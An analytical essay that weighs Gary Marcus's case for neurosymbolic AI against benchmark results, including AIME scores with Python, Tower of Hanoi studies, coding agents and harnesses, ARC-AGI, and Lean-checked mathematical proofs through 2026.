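*Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, also gives Marcus some support. Grok 4 scored 88% on a set of independently run mathematics competitions, against 85% for the previous best models. Epoch AI called this "a small step forward", which is not much for such a huge training run. But a score of 85% leaves little room for improvement, and only a year earlier language models could solve just the easiest of these problems.

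### Python alone, on a mathematics exam

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, is a cleaner test of symbolic tools because OpenAI reported scores with Python but no web search. On the 2025 exam, o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python, so its errors fell from about one question in nine to about one in sixty. The smaller o4-mini scored 99.5% with Python.

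OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores with Python to scores without it, because a computer makes the exam much easier. For example, the first problem of 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. A student has to notice that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which sum to 70. A program can try every base up to 1,000 and add up the ones that work, which gives the same answer without the idea the problem was meant to test.

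The warning is fair if the aim is to measure mathematical insight. It is less damaging to Marcus because the AIME result directly supports his point that a network can do things with a symbolic tool that it does poorly alone.

It doesn't support the claim about scale, however. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 12% of that year's AIME problems, while its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74%. Neither model used Python. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had added about 60 points before o3's interpreter added roughly ten. Those ten points are a small part of the improvement, though they may well have been the hardest to get.

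### The Tower of Hanoi

Marcus's other main exhibit is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, one first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

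T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method never changes, and a few lines of Python are enough for any number of discs:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

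In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move without using code. They ran each model 25 times at each size and checked the moves with a simulator, accepting any legal solution, however long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. The models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight discs and fell to almost zero with more. Near that point, the models started to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

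The result that helps Marcus most is that performance did not improve when the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. A network that can reproduce a rule but can't apply it 255 times in a row is very close to what he had been describing since the 1990s.

Lawsen (2025) wrote the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The blogger Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later admission that it was "obvious satire", which readers had mistaken for serious research. Marcus has since dismissed it as an error-ridden joke, but it does contain a correct objection.

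One of Lawsen's arguments was that the models ran out of space. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 discs but not for 13. This can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen's revised version concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then suggested that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that declined to list all the moves. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and a model that was only saving space would stop without making an illegal move. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven discs. The model put disc 5 on top of disc 3 at move 23, continued, and at move 63 said it had finished the puzzle, which takes 127 moves.

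Lawsen's other main objection was correct. Apple had also tested a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so the models had failed at something impossible. Apple's team dropped those cases and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments and partly supported each side. Models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in short steps, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

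Another possible explanation, that small errors accumulate, doesn't quite fit the data. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that usually makes an error around move 40 should fail a 31-move puzzle about half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Whatever the cause, Marcus is right that the network isn't reliable at long exact procedures.

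The difficulty disappears when models can answer in code. Lawsen asked several models, including o3, for a Lua program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. In preliminary tests they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen meant this as a defence of the models, but it supports Marcus's case equally well, because the network writes the program and an interpreter can run it.

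Apple's researchers deliberately ruled out tools because programs for these puzzles are common and probably appear in the training data, so a correct program would be weak evidence that a model can reason. They think tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores, but do "not improve their reasoning". If they are right, Marcus can use their paper to show that networks need help with exact procedures, but not to show that adding Python improves reasoning.

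### The robot version

Marcus returned to the puzzle in 2026 in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he praised a Tufts University study as further vindication of both Apple's paper and hybrids. The study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm on a Tower of Hanoi task with numbered blocks.

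One was π0, an open vision-language-action model. Such models are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The team trained it further on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle. The other was a hybrid, which learned from only 50 demonstrations of simple stacking. It used these to build a formal description of the possible moves. A classical planning program then worked out the sequence, and small neural networks carried out each step.

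With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for π0. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and π0 failed every time. The hybrid trained in 34 minutes, while π0 took more than a day and a half and used about 80 times as much energy.

π0's failure on three blocks was mostly one of dexterity, though Marcus read it as the same failure to generalise that Apple had found. Three blocks take seven moves. In a separate test of single moves, π0 succeeded 87% of the time and the hybrid 99%. If the moves were independent, π0 would finish all seven 38% of the time (0.87⁷) and the hybrid 93% (0.99⁷), which is close to what happened. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements rather than to choosing the wrong sequence. When they gave a second version of π0 a perfect plan, one step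 at a time, it never finished the puzzle.

The four-block result is better evidence for Marcus. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the movements they had learned for three blocks and carried the first block towards the wrong platform, even when the instructions named the right one. But the hybrid had help that π0 did not. Its training data was labelled to show which arrangements of blocks lead to which others, and at test time a user gave it the starting position and the goal in a form the planner could use.

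The study provides very little evidence about scale, because π0 is tiny compared with o3 or Grok 4 and the team didn't test a larger version. The only relevant result comes from a test in which three general models planned the moves from pictures and a statement of the rules. Two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, never produced a valid plan. GPT-5, which is much larger, produced an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. That isn't good enough for a factory, and the classical planner costs far less to run, but GPT-5 could still do most of the planning that the small models couldn't do at all.

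General models can also work inside a hybrid. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models did the planning and controlled a robot with the help of a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects in view and how they are arranged. They completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials from different starting positions. A scene graph is much closer to the records of individuals that Marcus asked for in 2001 than a Python interpreter is.

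Marcus concedes that the Tufts system is "purpose-built" and says he would prefer a general one that could work out what each occasion requires. The Tufts planner handles blocks and platforms because people set it up for them, whereas a model taking Humanity's Last Exam must work out how to represent each question before a symbolic tool can help.

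## How the post's forecasts have fared since July 2025

Marcus gave no dates for the post's predictions and hedged most of them with "likely" or "may", but five are specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026. He wrote that pure scaling was reaching diminishing returns, that code agents fail on complex tasks, that it may be a mistake to keep language models at the core of AI, that neurosymbolic methods would be a major part of its future, and that investments like Stargate were probably based on a misunderstanding of what drives progress.

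### Scaling without tools

The first test came within about a week. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. DeepMind said its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, worked in ordinary language from start to finish within the contest's time limit. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad mathematics.

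A year earlier, DeepMind had entered two hybrid systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. They scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* lists AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry among the successes of the neurosymbolic approach. DeepMind then did better with a model that wrote its proofs in prose.

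Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising too. In February 2026 Google reported that an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools, about ten points more than Grok 4 had scored with them. Tools still helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, which scored 40.0% without them and 53.1% with them, a gain almost identical to Grok 4's. The benefit Marcus noticed has therefore lasted, but scores without tools have risen past the level where he thought they were levelling off.

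These results don't show which kind of scaling was responsible, because all these models combine large-scale pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer better evidence about pretraining in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that answers this way has no interpreter and very little extra computation to draw on, so the ability has to come from its weights. Some of the improvement could come from better data or methods rather than size.

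Marcus was right about diminishing returns but wrong to suggest that there was little left to gain.

### Coding agents

Marcus wrote in the post that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning. He quoted the entrepreneur Phil Libin, who had found that o3 solved a problem "in 5 minutes, or never".

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures coding ability by estimating the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about an hour and a half for o3 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

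A model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable, however. When METR required Opus 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time, the length of task it could complete fell to about half an hour. Marcus's complaint therefore still has some truth, but "inevitably" was too strong, and he has in effect dropped it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he used the title phrase to describe Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

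### The dispute over Claude Code

Marcus was enthusiastic because the leaked source code of Claude Code contained a block of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He called this block the program's "kernel" and compared it to the classical AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He argued that Anthropic had found it could not trust a pure language model to match patterns exactly, and so had written explicit rules. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

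Marcus soon extended the argument to harnesses in general. In the World Science Festival interview *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he said most recent progress had come from the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and that the harness "is really symbolic AI". In May, Marcus (2026) described the trend on X as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

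Many of Marcus's readers disagreed. Some pointed out that the article he had relied on presented the huge function as an example of terrible engineering, not as the reason for the product's success. Others said that Claude Code was a front end that calls the model and organises its work, as many competing products do. One reader argued that if a long list of if-statements makes a system neurosymbolic, then the code that checks passwords at login makes ChatGPT neurosymbolic too. Marcus replied that he had called Claude Code far from perfect and had described neurosymbolic AI as only the start of a longer journey. In the post, he does concede that the symbolic part is "a mess".

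Claude Code is neurosymbolic on the broad definition, though the password objection shows how little that establishes. But Marcus also claimed that the symbolic part is what made the product better. The model needs a harness to open a file or run a test, but that doesn't explain why coding agents improved so much.

The timing suggests that the model mattered a lot. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, but programmers tend to date the big change to November. *November Inflection* (2026), on Martin Fowler's software site, attributes it to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", and quotes the programmer Simon Willison on models that improve step by step until they cross "an invisible capability line". The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic was also improving the harness during those months.

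A fairer comparison holds the harness fixed and changes the model. SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports in open-source software, has a leaderboard on which every model uses the same harness, about 100 lines of Python that give it a command line and little else. GPT-4o fixed about 22% of the bugs, o3 about 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. All three had the same symbolic tools, so the differences come from the models. Opus 4.5 also did this well without a 3,167-line function, which makes it hard to believe that such a function is the key to good coding.

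The reverse comparison, of one model with two harnesses, favours Marcus. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another, so the harness accounts for all 36 points. But the scores don't show whether the second harness did some of the reasoning or just made sure that the model still had its own notes on the next turn.

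Both causes are therefore real, and their shares depend on the task. Marcus's "not scaling" is wrong for coding, where the evidence is clearest.

### The language model at the core

Astra is also the best example so far of a system that builds symbolic models of a situation on the fly, which Marcus has wanted since 2020. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote itself compact notes listing the current level, the direction of a central hub, the length of each mechanism and what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen. Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating", though he added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was.

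Marcus has good reason to be pleased, because the notes have variables and structure and record the properties of particular objects. That comes much closer to the three requirements of *The Algebraic Mind* than a call to Python does. But a language model wrote the notes, and nothing in the published examples suggests that engineers designed the format for these games. Browning and LeCun had said that a network could learn to use symbols this way. The result also counts against the suggestion that language models should not be at the core, because here the language model built the symbolic model and then used it to play.

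*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic program built to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a language model. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples by varying a population of candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers suggest what to try.

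AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, which makes it very cheap, like the Tufts robot planner. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they say is better than either system achieves alone. This is direct evidence for Marcus's view that neural and symbolic approaches complement each other.

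It scores far below the best systems, though. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The three scores come from different sets of puzzles, and Deep Think uses far more computing power, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter much. Marcus said only that keeping language models at the core "may be" a mistake. A better design could still appear, but none has so far.

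### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is where a symbolic system has mattered most. Lean is a programming language in which people, or models, write proofs that a computer can check. A very small example looks like this:

```
theorem small_example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The part between the second colon and `:=` is the statement that adding 0 to any natural number leaves it unchanged. The part after `:=` is the proof, and `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition. Lean accepts this proof. It rejects the same proof for `0 + n = n`, which is also true but needs induction because of how Lean defines addition. Unlike a Python interpreter, Lean rejects any step that does not follow logically. A language model that works with Lean is therefore neurosymbolic in a much stronger sense than o3 with Python.

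On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. This tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

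The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. They compiled the code and used two tools to confirm that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Number theorists had already vetted that statement. The volunteers then ran the raw proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that another independent program separately checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

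Lean made the proof believable. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's informal account "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument himself, and a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude presumably also relied on Lean's error messages while writing the code, since 17 million lines would not all compile at the first attempt.

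*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he had the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Stepanov's older proof of a related theorem depends on functions that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to imitate the repeated vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum over primes of length X.

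### What Marcus made of the proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He thought current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The result also depended on Lean, which he described as a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and on Mathlib, more than two million lines that people had written over many years. Other fields have nothing like these, so he expected the achievement to generalise poorly, as Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory had.

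Marcus's point about Mathlib is strong. The second item in his 2020 programme was a large store of abstract knowledge in symbolic form, and Mathlib is such a store, built by hand as Cyc was but with far better results. Quanta Magazine also agrees that the proof seems to have needed its human guide. But Lean is mainly a checker, and calling it a solving system gives it credit that belongs to Alpöge and Claude. Marcus also complained that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was hardly elegant. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that three days later Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 478,000 lines, down from 17.5 million. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version himself, still didn't find Anthropic's version elegant.

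On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and these results are harder to fit into Marcus's account. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so no expert was guiding the model step by step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

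Lean played a smaller part here. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI said it would add more formalizations as it obtained them, which implies that the model had found many of the proofs before anyone put them into Lean. In its announcement, OpenAI described Lean only as a way to check proofs and didn't mention whether the model could run other code while it worked. The model succeeded on roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems it attempted. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

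One of the October results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the argument. The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Still, it shows that a model can produce a major proof that people can follow, not just one that a machine can check.

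Checking proofs in Lean also has a weakness that Marcus would recognise. When a model translates a written proof into Lean, Lean checks only the translation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. GPT-3 had a much more basic version of this problem with Cyc's logical language. Alpöge's proof avoids the problem, because people had written the formal statement in advance and there was no prose proof to mistranslate.

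The comparison with Deep Blue is unconvincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model and OpenAI's results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Marcus is more convincing when he says that progress comes fastest where a machine can verify the answer. Mathematics and programming both fit this pattern, and automatic checkers also help in training by supplying the rewards for reinforcement learning. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, likewise thinks that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

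The forecast that neurosymbolic AI would be a major part of the field has come true. Under the broad definition of neurosymbolic AI, it was already true in July 2025, because the leading chatbots could run code. The use of Lean, a proof checker, makes it true in a more interesting sense, at least in mathematics.

### The infrastructure bets

Even if Marcus had been right about pretraining, the huge spending on data centres would not necessarily have been a mistake, because companies also use them for reinforcement learning and for answering users. Agents that call tools for hours need a great deal of computing power. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000 to compute. If each failed attempt cost about as much, attempting all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

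In his November post, Marcus also said that AI was "still not profitable enough to warrant the massive investments", and noted that the Riemann proof had barely moved Anthropic's shares. The company's accounts are mixed. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

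Demand this large makes it hard to argue that the investors had simply misunderstood the technology. They may still lose money, because Anthropic can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.
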